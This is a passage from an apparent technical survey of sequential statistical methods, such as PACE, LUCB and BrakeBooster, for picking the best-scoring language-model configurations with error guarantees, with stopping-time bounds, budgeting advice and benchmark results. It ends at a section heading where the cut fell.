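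PACE can also determine whether one particular configuration belongs to the best m. It confirms that the configuration belongs by ruling out every group of m rivals that could all be at least as good, and that it doesn't by ruling out every group of K − m rivals that could all be no better. This can take far fewer tests than finding the whole set. When Kuang and Xia simulated twelve models and reduced the gap between third and fourth place from 0.10 to 0.005, the average number of tests needed to find the best three rose from 1,170 to 182,667. Deciding whether the first- or tenth-ranked model belonged to the best three took about 400 to 500 tests at every gap.

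### How disagreement affects the stopping time

If the gap at the cutoff is positive, the stopping time τ, counted in questions, satisfies

P(τ > t) ≤ A·exp(−c·√t)

for all sufficiently large t. Very long runs are therefore rare, and the average numbers of questions and tests are finite. The square root reflects the selective version's random full rounds. After t questions, the method can count on only about √t observations of a neglected configuration, and the bound limits the probability that its estimate is still misleading. The constants A and c depend on the unknown gap, so the bound cannot tell an evaluator how many questions to budget for. For an exact tie at the cutoff, no such bound is possible.

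A more useful estimate follows from the way wealth grows when two configurations are close. Let q be the average squared score difference, which for right-or-wrong scores is simply the share of questions on which the two disagree. For a small gap, the logarithm of the wealth after n questions is roughly n·gap²/(2q) − ½·ln(1/gap), where the second term is the cost of learning how much to bet. Setting this equal to ln(1/α) gives

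n ≈ (2q/gap²)·( ln(1/α) + ½·ln(1/gap) ).

For A and B, this is about 580 questions if they disagree on 10% of questions and 2,400 if they answer independently. Even if all five configurations answered all 580 questions, the total would be 2,900 tests, compared with 26,700 for LUCB with the stitched bound. Sharing questions reduces the total by a factor of about four. The rest of the reduction comes from betting, comparing the means directly, and using the whole of δ for one account.

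### Simulated tests of correlation and gap size

To test the effect of correlation, Kuang and Xia simulated twelve models that answered each question right or wrong, with the task of finding the best three. The top two models had an accuracy of 0.75, the third 0.525, the fourth 0.475, and the other eight 0.25. Each question had a difficulty shared by all the models, which made their scores correlated. A parameter ρ controlled the strength of this effect without changing any model's accuracy. They ran each setting 100 times at an error level of 5%.

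| Method | Counted in | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, every model answers | Questions | 2,138 | 480 |
| PACE, selective | Tests | 5,659 | 1,616 |
| RankCS with retirement | Tests | 8,439 | 2,804 |

The rough formula gives about 1,800 and 540 questions for the first row. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the third and fourth models disagree falls from half to about 15%.

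KL-LUCB and LUCB++ gained nothing from the correlation, because they draw a new question for every test. With these accuracies, KL-LUCB needed about 43,000 tests and LUCB++ about 22,800. Selective PACE needed a quarter as many tests as LUCB++ even at ρ = 0, where there is no shared difficulty to cancel, so most of that saving must come from its stopping rule. At ρ = 0.9, it needed 7% as many as LUCB++. If every model answers every question, PACE uses about 25,700 tests at ρ = 0, more than LUCB++.

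Kuang and Xia also reversed the effect of difficulty for the nine weaker models, so that questions hard for the top three were easy for the rest. Selective PACE then needed 8,358 tests, 48% more than with independent scores but still fewer than the LUCB methods.

In the experiment with ten models and a shrinking gap, tests per question fell from 4.35 at a gap of 0.12 to 2.16 at 0.015. So for most of a long run, the third and fourth models are answering the same questions. RankCS with retirement needed 70% more tests than selective PACE at the widest gap and 51% more at the narrowest.

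### Real benchmarks and near-ties

To test on real answers, Kuang and Xia chose fifteen of the 395 leaderboard models, spaced evenly across the ranking, and looked for the best five. In each run they drew up to 100,000 questions at random with replacement, and they did 100 runs on each benchmark. The table gives the average number of tests. The last column gives the number needed to ask every model each question once.

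| Benchmark | Gap between 5th and 6th | PACE, selective | RankCS with retirement | PACE, every model answers | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.0097 | 52,630 | 83,441 | 286,979 | 210,630 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0073 | 35,201 | 56,569 | 134,734 | 150,630 |
| GSM8K | 0.1039 | 1,576 | 2,451 | 4,956 | 19,785 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.0163 | 14,214 | 22,894 | 65,624 | 12,255 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0134 | 36,652 | 56,821 | 116,128 | 19,005 |
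| ARC-Challenge | 0.0128 | 27,351 | 44,384 | 127,419 | 17,580 |

Selective PACE used 36% to 38% fewer tests than RankCS with retirement, but on the three smallest benchmarks it used more tests than running the whole benchmark once. An evaluator who only wants the five highest averages on those questions can therefore get them with fewer tests by running every question once. PACE is worthwhile on these benchmarks only if new questions keep coming from a wider population, which the experiment simulates by drawing the same questions repeatedly.

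Even when every method uses paired scores, the number of tests needed depends on the bound and the correction. On GSM8K, an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence for each pair's difference, with the error level divided among all 105 pairs, needed 14,461 tests, while PACE needed 4,956 with every model answering.

The hardest test used the twenty near-tied HellaSwag models and the twenty highest-scoring models on MMLU, where the gap between fifth and sixth place was 0.0004. With a limit of 10 million questions, PACE finished all 100 runs on both benchmarks, while RankCS finished one run on MMLU and three on HellaSwag.

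The size of the bets explains most of this difference. When the gap is small, a bet gains on average only if λ is below about 2·gap/q, where q is the disagreement rate. With the HellaSwag gap of 0.0006 and 10% disagreement, the limit is 0.012, but the smallest λ in RankCS is 0.03. When Kuang and Xia gave RankCS the betting rule from PACE, it finished 83 runs on MMLU and all 100 on HellaSwag. It still averaged 4.04 million questions on HellaSwag, nearly twice as many as PACE.

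PACE made few errors in any of these experiments. The table gives the number of wrong answers per 100 runs.

| Setting | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Twelve models, ρ = 0.2 | 1 |
| Twelve models, every other correlation | 0 |
| Ten models, gap of 0.03 | 2 |
| Every other gap and number of models | 0 |
| One chosen model against a near-tie at the cutoff | 0 |
| Fifteen leaderboard models, all six benchmarks | 0 |
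| Twenty near-tied models, MMLU | 1 |
| Twenty near-tied models, HellaSwag | 0 |

These counts are consistent with the 5% limit, but 100 runs are too few to confirm it for a single setting, since two errors in 100 are also compatible with a true error rate of 6%.

### When judges only state a preference

In some evaluations, two models answer the same prompt and a person or another model picks the better answer, so the models don't get separate scores. For such data, SERPANT, from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses an e-process for each pairwise claim and chooses the next pair from earlier results, as in a tournament. It limits the probability of ever making a false claim about any pair, so the evaluator can stop at any time. According to Khosravi and Huo, it does this by testing each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs at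 level α/(K(K − 1)), and it then adds the comparisons that follow logically from those already established.

A preference shows which model won but not by how much, so the model that wins most comparisons may not have the highest mean score. For example, if model A scores 0.6 on every question and model B scores 0.5 on 70% of questions and 1.0 on the rest, A wins 70% of comparisons, but B has the higher mean, 0.65.

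Converting right-or-wrong scores into preferences also loses information. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* does this to include SERPANT in its comparisons, and breaks ties with fair coins. Suppose A and B disagree on 10% of questions, and A wins 52% of all comparisons once coin flips decide the other 90%. The logarithm of the wealth can then grow by at most 0.0008 per question on average, about a tenth of the 0.0082 available from the original scores. SERPANT suits human preferences, for which no better scores exist, but an evaluator with an answer key would do better to bet on score differences.

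### Planned looks without a correction for many pairs

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a group-sequential test, which checks the results after each batch of questions. The number of looks must be fixed beforehand, as with McPherson's thresholds for planned looks. The test's thresholds follow a method that Stuart Pocock published in 1977 and rely on a normal approximation.

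Arviv and colleagues used recorded answers from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that process both images and text. They compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models in batches of 100 questions. Pairs more than two points apart on a 100-point scale usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it. The sequential test separated 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. This shows that 1,200 questions are too few for many of these pairs, but not that the sequential test is more efficient, because it could use up to 14,400 questions per pair.

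Arviv and colleagues do not correct for comparing several pairs, which they describe as a simplification, so their 5% limit on the error rate applies to each pair separately. Suppose an evaluator compares K configurations and picks the one that beats every rival in these tests. The choice can be wrong only if one of the K − 1 weaker configurations beats the true best by chance. The guaranteed limit on the error rate is therefore 4 × 5% = 20% with five configurations, and it exceeds 100% with fifty, which makes it useless. The actual error rate may be much lower if most rivals are far behind. To guarantee 5% for five configurations, the evaluator can run each test at 1.25%. Ranking all five requires correcting for all ten pairs.

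### The question population and the number of candidates

PACE's guarantee requires each question to be an independent draw from one fixed population, though scores on the same question may depend on each other in any way. Suppose A is better at law, B is better at mathematics, and the two are equal over the whole benchmark. If the evaluator asks all the law questions first, A's wealth against B can pass any threshold before the first mathematics question. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* raises the same problem for SERPANT on benchmarks with varied questions.

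Drawing the questions at random solves this problem for a fixed benchmark. RankCS also has a version for questions drawn without replacement. Neither method covers a population that changes during the run, for example because users start asking about different topics, and Kuang and Xia leave that case open.

The number of accounts in PACE can also become a problem. Finding the best five of fifteen models requires 3,003 accounts at the start, finding the best five of twenty requires 15,504, and finding the best ten of fifty requires more than 10 billion. Finding only the single best configuration avoids this problem because it requires one account per configuration.

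## How long runs last and what to do when the budget ends first

The average number of tests is a poor basis for a budget. Suppose 999 runs out of 1,000 take 40,000 tests each and the remaining run takes 46 million. The average is about 86,000 tests, which is more than twice the length of a typical run and far too short for the long one. An evaluator needs to know how likely a run is to exceed the budget and what to report if it does.

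### Average, high-probability and tail bounds

Let τ be the number of tests in a run. Researchers limit it in three ways.

- A bound in expectation limits the average, E[τ]. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of runs can then take ten times this limit or longer.
- A high-probability bound gives one number T such that P(τ ≥ T) ≤ δ. It sets no limit for the remaining runs, which may never stop.
- A tail bound limits P(τ ≥ T) for every T above some threshold, and the limit shrinks to zero as T grows.

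*Fixing the Loose Brake* (Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes high-probability bounds for using the same δ for the probability of a wrong answer and the probability of a long run. An evaluator might accept a wrong answer in 10% of runs but want no more than 0.1% of runs to exceed the budget. Results for very small δ, such as the one for Track-and-Stop, cover only the average run length and don't bound its tail.

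A procedure that never stops is δ-correct, so some definitions, such as the one in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), also require it to stop with probability 1.

### The tail bound for LUCB1

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proved a tail bound for LUCB1 in terms of the complexity measure H. Let

T* = 146·H·ln(H/δ), rounded up.

For every T ≥ T*, the probability that LUCB1 is still running after T rounds of two tests each is at most 4δ/T².

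The proof adds up failure probabilities over the last T/2 rounds. If the run is still going after T rounds, then in at least one of these rounds an interval must lie entirely on the wrong side of the midpoint between the top two means, or still contain the midpoint after an unusually large number of tests. In round t, the probability of an interval on the wrong side is at most 4δ/(5t³), and the other failure is much less likely. The probability that the run is still going after T rounds is therefore at most 3.2·δ/T² plus a small remainder.

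The tail bound implies that the average is finite. If R is the number of rounds, then

E[R] = Σ P(R > T) ≤ T* + Σ 4δ/T²,

where the first sum runs over all T ≥ 0 and the second over T ≥ T*. Even if the second sum started at T = 1, it would come to only 0.33 rounds at δ = 0.05. A high-probability bound would not be enough for this argument, because P(R > T) could stay at δ forever and make the sum infinite. For the average of R², the same calculation has terms of order δ/T, which add up to infinity. The bound therefore does not establish that the variance of the run length is finite.

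In the running example, T* is about 2.05 million rounds, or 4.1 million tests. The probability that LUCB1 is still running then is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound guarantees that LUCB1 stops, but it does not apply to smaller T, so an evaluator cannot use it to calculate the risk of exceeding 50,000 tests. The tail bound for PACE does not help either, because its constants depend on the unknown gap.

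### How a run can fail to stop

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that successive elimination and KL-LUCB run forever with positive probability, even when there is a single best configuration. Their version of KL-LUCB simplifies the algorithm by Tánczos, Nowak and Mankoff. It is LUCB with a radius for each configuration that depends only on how often the evaluator has tested it, as in the running example's confidence sequences.

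The proof uses three configurations whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. A run can fail to stop as follows.

1. The best configuration's first score is so low that its upper bound is below the lower bounds of the other two.
2. Successive elimination discards it. KL-LUCB keeps it, but tests only the other two because their upper bounds remain higher.
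3. The other two have the same mean. As long as both intervals contain 0.9, they overlap and the run continues.

LUCB1 avoids this because its radius grows with the round number.

At δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of running forever exceeds roughly 10⁻²⁹⁹. An upper limit on that probability is more useful. LUCB can run forever on a problem like this only if the best configuration's upper bound falls to or below the mean of its tied rivals, and so below its own true mean, and stays there. If the running example had a sixth configuration, F, with the same mean as B, this would happen in at most 0.4% of runs with the stitched bound at δ = 0.05.

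A near-tie can be almost as bad. If F's mean were 0.679 and A got stuck, LUCB would need about 46 million tests to separate B from F, and would then name the wrong configuration. An ordinary run of this six-configuration problem takes about 39,000 tests, so if one run in 1,000 got stuck this way, the average number of tests would more than double.

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated successive elimination 1,000 times on their three-configuration example, with δ = 0.01, and cut off any run that reached 30,000 tests. Every run they cut off had already discarded the best configuration. In a further experiment with 100,000 runs, a substantial share failed to finish for δ ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1.

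These simulations do not show how often LUCB gets stuck. Successive elimination never brings back a discarded configuration, whereas LUCB returns to a configuration when the other upper bounds fall below its own. The published pseudocode for successive elimination also discards a configuration when its sample mean is one radius below the highest, although the proof requires two. With two radii, a calculation using the normal distribution suggests that the best configuration would be discarded in only about one run in a million at δ = 0.01, so 1,000 runs would be very unlikely to include one.

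Even with a positive tolerance ε, runs stuck on a tie can take on the order of K/ε² tests when the high-probability bound is much smaller.

### Two remedies with exponential tails

A run length has an exponential tail if P(τ ≥ T) falls roughly like exp(−T/κ) for some constant κ, apart from logarithmic factors. The run length then has a finite average and a high-probability bound at any level. Testing all configurations equally until the intervals separate has this property, but it uses many tests on weak configurations. Balagopalan and colleagues know of no such guarantee for earlier adaptive algorithms. LUCB1 has only the polynomial bound above, although its true tail may be lighter, and Track-and-Stop has no proved tail bound of this kind.

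They propose two methods that achieve exponential tails by starting again with new data. The first, FC-DSH, repeats a fixed-budget algorithm called Sequential Halving.

1. Test all configurations equally, keep the better half, and repeat with the survivors until one is left.
2. Stop if the survivor's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound that each of the others had when it dropped out.
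3. Otherwise, discard all the scores, double the budget and go back to step 1.

An unlucky start affects only one phase. The run continues past a phase only if that phase fails, and the probability of failure decreases exponentially with the phase's budget.

BrakeBooster can be added to any algorithm that has a high-probability bound. It runs many independent copies of the algorithm, each with a maximum number of tests. If more than half of the copies reach the maximum, it tries other combinations of more copies and higher maximums. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer among the copies that stopped. Each copy's error level can be as high as 3.4%. The final answer can be wrong only if at least a quarter of all copies stop with a wrong answer, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of copies grows.

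In a simulation with four configurations, one with a mean of 1.0 and three with means of 0.9, all 1,000 runs of successive elimination with BrakeBooster stopped within a million tests, while some runs without it did not. By about 50,000 tests, the share of finished runs was as high with BrakeBooster as without it. The simulation multiplied the number of copies and the maximum by 1.2 each time, whereas the proof doubles them.

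Both methods require many tests. At δ = 0.05, BrakeBooster starts with 15 copies that cannot share scores, so it needs roughly 15 times as many tests as a single run. In the running example, the proved tail bound for FC-DSH applies only above 20 million tests and falls below LUCB1's only after more than 200 million. Balagopalan and colleagues present the methods as proof that exponential tails are possible, and acknowledge that discarding data is impractical.

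### When a cap ends the run

A cap is the largest number of tests the evaluator is willing to run. If a run reaches the cap before it meets the separation rule, the evaluator cannot name a winner with error level δ. The confidence sequences are still valid, so the evaluator can report which configurations the intervals exclude and how far the leader may be from the best.

Suppose the running example has a cap of 10,000 tests, LUCB uses the stitched bound, and the sample means equal the true means. At the cap, A has had 5,000 tests and its interval is 0.688 to 0.752. B has had about 4,350 tests, and its upper bound is 0.714. The evaluator can therefore claim that A is within 0.026 of the best.

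The evaluator cannot yet exclude C, D or E. Under LUCB the rivals' upper bounds fall together, and at the cap they are all about 0.714, which is above A's lower bound. About 400 extra tests, divided among C, D and E, would bring their upper bounds below A's lower bound. An evaluator who expects to reach the cap should therefore save the last few hundred tests for these weaker configurations. The evaluator can then also claim that the best configuration is A or B, and the 5% error limit covers both claims together.

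The configuration leading when the budget runs out is often the right choice, even if LUCB has not certified it. With these numbers of tests, B would have a higher sample mean than A in fewer than one run in 10,000. But this calculation uses the true means, which the evaluator does not know. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) notes that LUCB can return its current leader after any number of tests, because ε affects only the stopping rule. In one of its experiments, LUCB needed several million samples to certify that a configuration was within about 0.32 of the best.

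If more money becomes available, the evaluator can resume the run with the same scores and intervals. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe a way to guarantee an answer within ε of the best after a limited number of tests. The evaluator first runs LUCB1 with error level δ/2. If LUCB1 has not stopped after on the order of (K/ε²)·log(1/δ) rounds, the evaluator starts again with Halving, a simpler algorithm whose number of tests is fixed in advance. The cap must be large enough to cover both the LUCB1 rounds and the Halving run.

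### Methods designed for a fixed budget

An evaluator who must decide by a deadline may prefer a method that makes the best use of a fixed number of tests. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) finds that this is no harder than identifying the best configuration at a fixed confidence level, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed budget, though, the evaluator does not learn how reliable the answer is.

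At each step, UCB-E tests the configuration with the highest value of X̄ᵢ + √(a/nᵢ), where X̄ᵢ is the configuration's sample mean, nᵢ is its number of tests, and a controls how much the method explores. When the budget runs out, it returns the configuration with the highest sample mean. Its error bound requires a value of a that depends on H, which in turn depends on the unknown gaps. Sequential Halving needs no such setting, but its error probability also depends on the gaps.

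*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies UCB-E to language models and adds a version, UCB-E-LRF, that predicts missing scores. Like the method of Wu and colleagues, UCB-E-LRF represents each configuration and each question by a short list of numbers. It fits these numbers many times, leaving out some scores at random each time, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. That spread does not reflect errors that all the fits share.

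*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) presents PULSE, which corrects this kind of bias using the difference between the real and predicted scores on each tested question, as Hsu and Shekhar do. PULSE also gives the predictions less weight when they are uninformative. In the experiments, a variant that treated predictions as real scores did worse at every budget than UCB-E without predictions.

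PULSE reached 95% accuracy with up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E, where accuracy is the share of 500 runs that named the best model. An evaluator cannot tell in advance which budget gives 95%, because that depends on the unknown gap. The theorem for PULSE does not help at this scale, because with 1,000 models, a gap of 0.02 and the experiment's budget of 540,800 calls, its lower bound on the probability of success is below zero. The intervals also hold only for a single number of tests, so they are not confidence sequences and need a further correction before the evaluator can use them to stop early.

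*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) takes a Bayesian approach that includes the price of each test. A configuration's Gittins index is the lowest guaranteed score worth accepting instead of testing that configuration further. The index is high for configurations that look good, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. The method tests the configuration with the highest index and stops when that configuration has already answered the whole benchmark.

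This rule maximizes the expected score minus the cost of testing, among procedures that may choose only a configuration with a complete set of answers. The proof assumes normally distributed scores with a known variance and independent normal priors. The rule does not limit the probability of a wrong choice. The results also depend on the prior. A prior estimated from related data helped on hard subjects but could do worse than a general prior on easy subjects.

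| Method | Tested on | Tests needed | Limit on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-E | GSM8K (122 configurations) and PIQA (103), 1,000 questions each | Budget of 10% of a full evaluation | Depends on the unknown gaps |
| UCB-E-LRF | The same | The same | No correction for biased predictions |
| PULSE | MMLU-Pro and a set of five benchmarks, 1,000 models at a time | Up to 46% fewer than UCB-E | Depends on the unknown gaps |
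| Gittins index | GSM8K, PIQA and 57 MMLU subjects with 1,500 configurations each | As little as about 1% of a full evaluation | None |

The figures in the first two rows and the last row come from experiments by Xie and colleagues, who measured regret, the difference in mean score between the best configuration and the one the method named. The Gittins method usually reached a low regret with fewer tests than either version of UCB-E. A method can reach low regret without finding the best configuration, since many of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt may be almost equally good. This matters to an evaluator who wants to publish which model is best, but it may not matter to one who only wants a good prompt.

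### Planning a run

The evaluator can make most of the decisions before the first test.

1. Choose δ, the type of interval and the largest tolerance ε that would still be useful for the decision.
2. Guess the gap from earlier versions of the configurations, a public leaderboard or a small pilot. Consider smaller gaps as well, because guesses are often too optimistic.
3. Compute the expected number of tests. With the stitched bound at α = 0.01, each of the top two needs about 2.89·(ln ln(n/2) + 5.00)/(gap + ε)² tests, where n is the result itself. A few rounds of substitution are enough to find it.
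4. Set the cap at about twice the expected total, if the budget allows.
5. Decide what to report if the run reaches the cap, and reserve tests for excluding weak configurations.

The table shows the expected totals for the running example when B's mean, and therefore the gap, changes.

| Gap between A and B | ε = 0 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 26,700 | 12,000 |
| 0.02 | 106,500 | 26,500 |
| 0.01 | 431,000 | 47,000 |
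| 0 | No limit | 106,000 |

With ε = 0.02, the expected number of tests is finite even if A and B are tied, so an evaluator who can run 106,000 tests has a good chance of getting an answer whatever the gap between them.

The factor of two in step 4 allows for runs that last longer than expected by chance. A run can continue past N tests only if the intervals still overlap by more than ε after those N tests. For the running example, a normal approximation puts the probability of this overlap at about 6% after 1.5 times the expected total number of tests and 0.2% after twice that total. These figures leave out the rare runs in which A gets stuck, but they are far more useful for planning than the proved tail bounds.

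If the expected total is well above the budget, the evaluator should change the plan before starting. With a budget of 20,000 tests and a gap of 0.01, the evaluator can expect the run to stop within budget only if ε is at least about 0.036. If that ε is too large to be useful, the evaluator can test the configurations on the same questions and bet on the differences, plan to report a set of configurations instead of a single winner, or use a fixed-budget method and give up the error limit.

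## Error rates and coverage in practice

An evaluator who sets δ = 0.05 and uses valid intervals will usually pick the wrong winner in far less than 5% of runs. Many simulations produce no wrong winners. The low rate has several causes, none of which protects a run that violates the intervals' assumptions.

### Coverage and wrong winners

Three kinds of error have very different probabilities: an interval missing the true mean at one particular sample size, an interval missing it at some point during the run, and the procedure selecting the wrong configuration.

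For a configuration with 50% accuracy and the normal mixture tuned for 1,000 questions at α = 0.01, the radius at question 1,000 is about 3.6 standard errors, so the interval misses the true mean in only 0.04% of runs. By a rough calculation, the probability of at least one miss is about 0.7% over the first 10,000 questions and just under 1% over a run that never ends. The sequence thus uses almost all of its error level in the long run, even though the interval looks much too wide at any single sample size. A simulation that checks coverage only at question 1,000 therefore cannot show that a narrower confidence sequence would be safe.

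Wrong winners are even rarer, and in the running example LUCB with this mixture names a wrong configuration in roughly one run in a million. This is most likely to happen when A starts so badly that its upper bound drops below 0.68 within a few hundred tests. LUCB then neglects A, and B beats the rest.

### Where the slack comes from

Part of the difference between one in a million and 5% comes from dividing δ among the configurations. Each of the five gets 1%, split evenly between the two sides of its interval. Only one side of each interval can cause a wrong answer, so half of δ goes unused. The lower bounds of C, D and E would have to be wrong by about 0.1 or more to matter, so the only real risks are A's upper bound and B's lower bound, which together account for 1% of the allowed 5%.

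Loose tail bounds add more slack. At 95% accuracy, the mixture's radius after 1,000 questions is 8.2 standard errors, because the bound allows for a variance of 0.25. Likelihood-ratio thresholds are also loose. Garivier and Kaufmann's proof must bound the highest likelihood that any pair of means gives the scores. This maximum is not itself a probability, so the proof replaces it with an average over all means, which can be smaller by a factor of up to 2√n for a configuration with n scores. For two configurations, the factors multiply to at most 2t, where t is the total number of tests. In the running example, ln(2t) makes up 10.4 of the final threshold of 14.8, and ln(1/δ) only 3.0.

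Overshoot is a smaller effect. Ville's inequality limits the probability of reaching a wealth of 20 to 1/20, but if wealth typically lands at 25 when it passes 20, the true probability is closer to 1/25. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* measures this effect for Wald's test on data from a marketing experiment. In that experiment, 1.25% of customers who received an e-mail bought something, compared with 0.57% of those who did not. Each purchase multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.2, so the ratio often jumps well past its upper limit. Across purchases and website visits, the false-positive rate was 77% to 82% of its nominal level. Overshoot hardly matters in a LUCB run with thousands of tests, since each score moves the intervals only slightly.

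Many misses don't change the winner. If A's upper bound falls to 0.715, its interval misses the true mean, but A remains a candidate and later tests usually correct the estimate. A miss can change the winner only if it is in the harmful direction, is large enough to put A behind B, and happens before the run stops. If the gap between A and B is tiny, a small miss would be enough, but the run would take so long that few evaluators would finish it.

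### Experiments with few errors

In their 2013 simulations of lil'UCB, Jamieson and colleagues saw far fewer errors than δ = 0.1 allows. They used normally distributed scores and up to 10,000 configurations. In one scenario, the best configuration's mean was 0.5 higher than that of every other configuration. In the other two, the means declined gradually from the best. They also ran a heuristic version with a smaller confidence radius, which stopped once one configuration had 1 + 10/K times as many tests as all the others together, where K is the number of configurations. The proved algorithm required nine times as many. The heuristic had no guarantee, but it named the best configuration in every one of tens of thousands of runs, whereas an error rate of 10% would have produced thousands of wrong answers.

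Jamieson and colleagues also recorded how soon the configuration with the highest sample mean was the best one. The UCB methods reached a given accuracy at least twice as fast as successive elimination, even though the methods stopped at similar times. They concluded that the stopping rules were still too conservative.

The experiment on trained models in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* used two problems based on published accuracies. The first compared 34 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, where the top two differed by 1.6 percentage points. The second compared 11 language models on MMLU. Each test scored the answer to a randomly drawn question as right or wrong.

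The experiments compared Track-and-Stop, round-robin testing, and T3C, which picks a likely leader at random and divides its tests equally between that leader and the rival hardest to tell apart from it. All three stopped when a likelihood ratio crossed a threshold. Track-and-Stop ran with the proved thresholds of Garivier and Kaufmann and of Kaufmann and Koolen, and with the unproved threshold ln((ln t + 1)/δ). The other two algorithms used only the Garivier and Kaufmann threshold. The experiments used five values of δ from 0.1 to 0.000001 and covered 50 settings in total, with 400 runs each.

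Of the 20,000 runs, 19,999 stopped, and one of those selected the wrong model. That run used the unproved threshold on MMLU with δ = 0.1. If every setting had erred as often as its δ allows, about 444 runs would have selected the wrong model.

The next table compares the thresholds for Track-and-Stop and T3C. The middle column shows how much evidence, in units of log-likelihood, the runs collected beyond the minimum in the lower bound, which is 1.8 at δ = 0.1 and 13.8 at δ = 0.000001. The last column estimates how often a run would name the same winner if that model were tied with its closest rival.

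| Threshold | Evidence beyond the minimum | Estimated error at a tie, as a share of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Garivier and Kaufmann | 14.6 to 20.8 | At most 0.0002% |
| Kaufmann and Koolen | 38.6 to 45.0 | Below one part in 10¹⁵ |
| ln((ln t + 1)/δ), unproved | 4.0 to 6.5 | 2% to 14% |

The excess hardly depends on δ, so it is proportionally largest at ordinary error levels. At δ = 0.1, Track-and-Stop and T3C with the first threshold needed 9 to 15 times as many tests as the lower bound. The estimates in the last column are too low. In two-configuration problems with an exact solution, the same method underestimated the error by a factor of up to about seven. Correcting for this would still leave the error rates of the two proved thresholds far below δ.

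Stopping times varied more than error rates. On CIFAR-10, the longest Track-and-Stop run took up to 7 times the average for its setting with the first threshold and up to 15 times with the unproved one. The longest T3C run took only 1.9 times its average, which suggests that the sampling rule caused the long runs. Only one run did not stop. It used Track-and-Stop with the unproved threshold and reached its cap after about 825,000 tests. In a repeat with 4,500 new runs at δ = 0.000001, the average was about 82,000 tests, but one run was still going after 951,851, with the right model in the lead. A cap at twice the average would cut off such runs, and the evaluator would have to report the comparison as unfinished, though this would not count as an error.

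### The case for lower thresholds

Lower thresholds would save many tests. In the running example, Track-and-Stop with the threshold ln((ln t + 1)/δ) would need about 5,800 tests if the sample means equalled the true means, compared with 16,300 for the proved threshold. Garivier and Kaufmann judged even the lower threshold too conservative in their simulations. An evaluator might reasonably object to running almost three times as many tests to prevent errors that nobody observes.

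One reply is that these observations are weaker evidence than they seem. With no errors in 400 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, so the runs are too few to check a δ of 0.001 or less. The experiments also cover only particular sets of means, whereas δ-correctness must also hold for sets that nobody has simulated.

A stronger reply is that the popular threshold does break the promise. Suppose an evaluator tests two configurations equally often, with normally distributed scores. Let S be the sum of n score differences, scaled to have variance 1 each. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then S²/(2n), so the run stops when

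|S| > √( 2n·ln((ln t + 1)/δ) ).

As the run grows longer, ln(1/δ) becomes negligible beside ln ln t, and the ratio of this boundary to √(2n·ln ln n) approaches 1. Jamieson and colleagues use a result by the statistician Roger Farrell to show that this boundary is too low. The error probability approaches one half as the gap shrinks, whatever δ the evaluator chose, just as it does for a fixed-level test repeated until it declares a winner.

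The failure develops very slowly because ln ln t barely grows, so simulations of even a hundred thousand tests would rarely reveal it. An evaluator who knows that tiny gaps are impossible or unimportant may accept the threshold, but should then report an error rate simulated over a stated range of gaps and not claim δ-correctness. A better proof often saves as many tests. PACE allocates all of δ to the account for the correct answer, has a guarantee, and still made at most two errors per 100 runs.

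### What to report at the stop

When LUCB stops, all K confidence sequences are valid together. The evaluator can publish the winner, an interval for every configuration and a bound on the difference between any two of them, all under the same 5% error limit, even if the evaluator chooses the comparisons after seeing the results. This requires two-sided intervals at level δ/K. LUCB++ gives each upper bound an error level of δ/2, which is enough for choosing a winner but not for publishing all the upper bounds together.

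The sample means need more care, because they can be biased. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for any fixed configuration:

bias = −Cov(sample mean, number of tests) / (average number of tests).

A configuration's sample mean is too low on average if high scores lead to more tests of it (a positive covariance between the sample mean and the number of tests), and too high if high scores end the run sooner (a negative covariance). For example, if an evaluator tests A until its first right answer, the sample mean averages 0.845, although A's true accuracy is 0.72. Reporting the sample mean of whichever configuration looks best adds more upward bias.

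In best-configuration identification these effects act together, so the overall bias could be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues prove that the sample mean of lil'UCB's winner is always biased upward, but they leave open whether this holds for other algorithms. In their simulations, larger gaps produced more bias because the runs were shorter. They also simulated a test that alternates between two configurations and stops when the first is clearly ahead. The first configuration's sample mean was too high and the second's too low, so the test overstated the first one's lead.

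For LUCB in the running example, the bias is small. In a rough calculation for A and B with the normal mixture, the average observed lead is 0.042 instead of the true 0.040. An evaluator could remove the bias by testing the winner on a fixed number of new questions, but would need about 50,000 of them to reduce the standard error to 0.002. Publishing the interval needs no further tests, and its coverage already allows for the adaptive sampling and stopping. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the sample mean still approaches the true mean as the number of tests grows.

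### How the guarantee fails, and how to repair it

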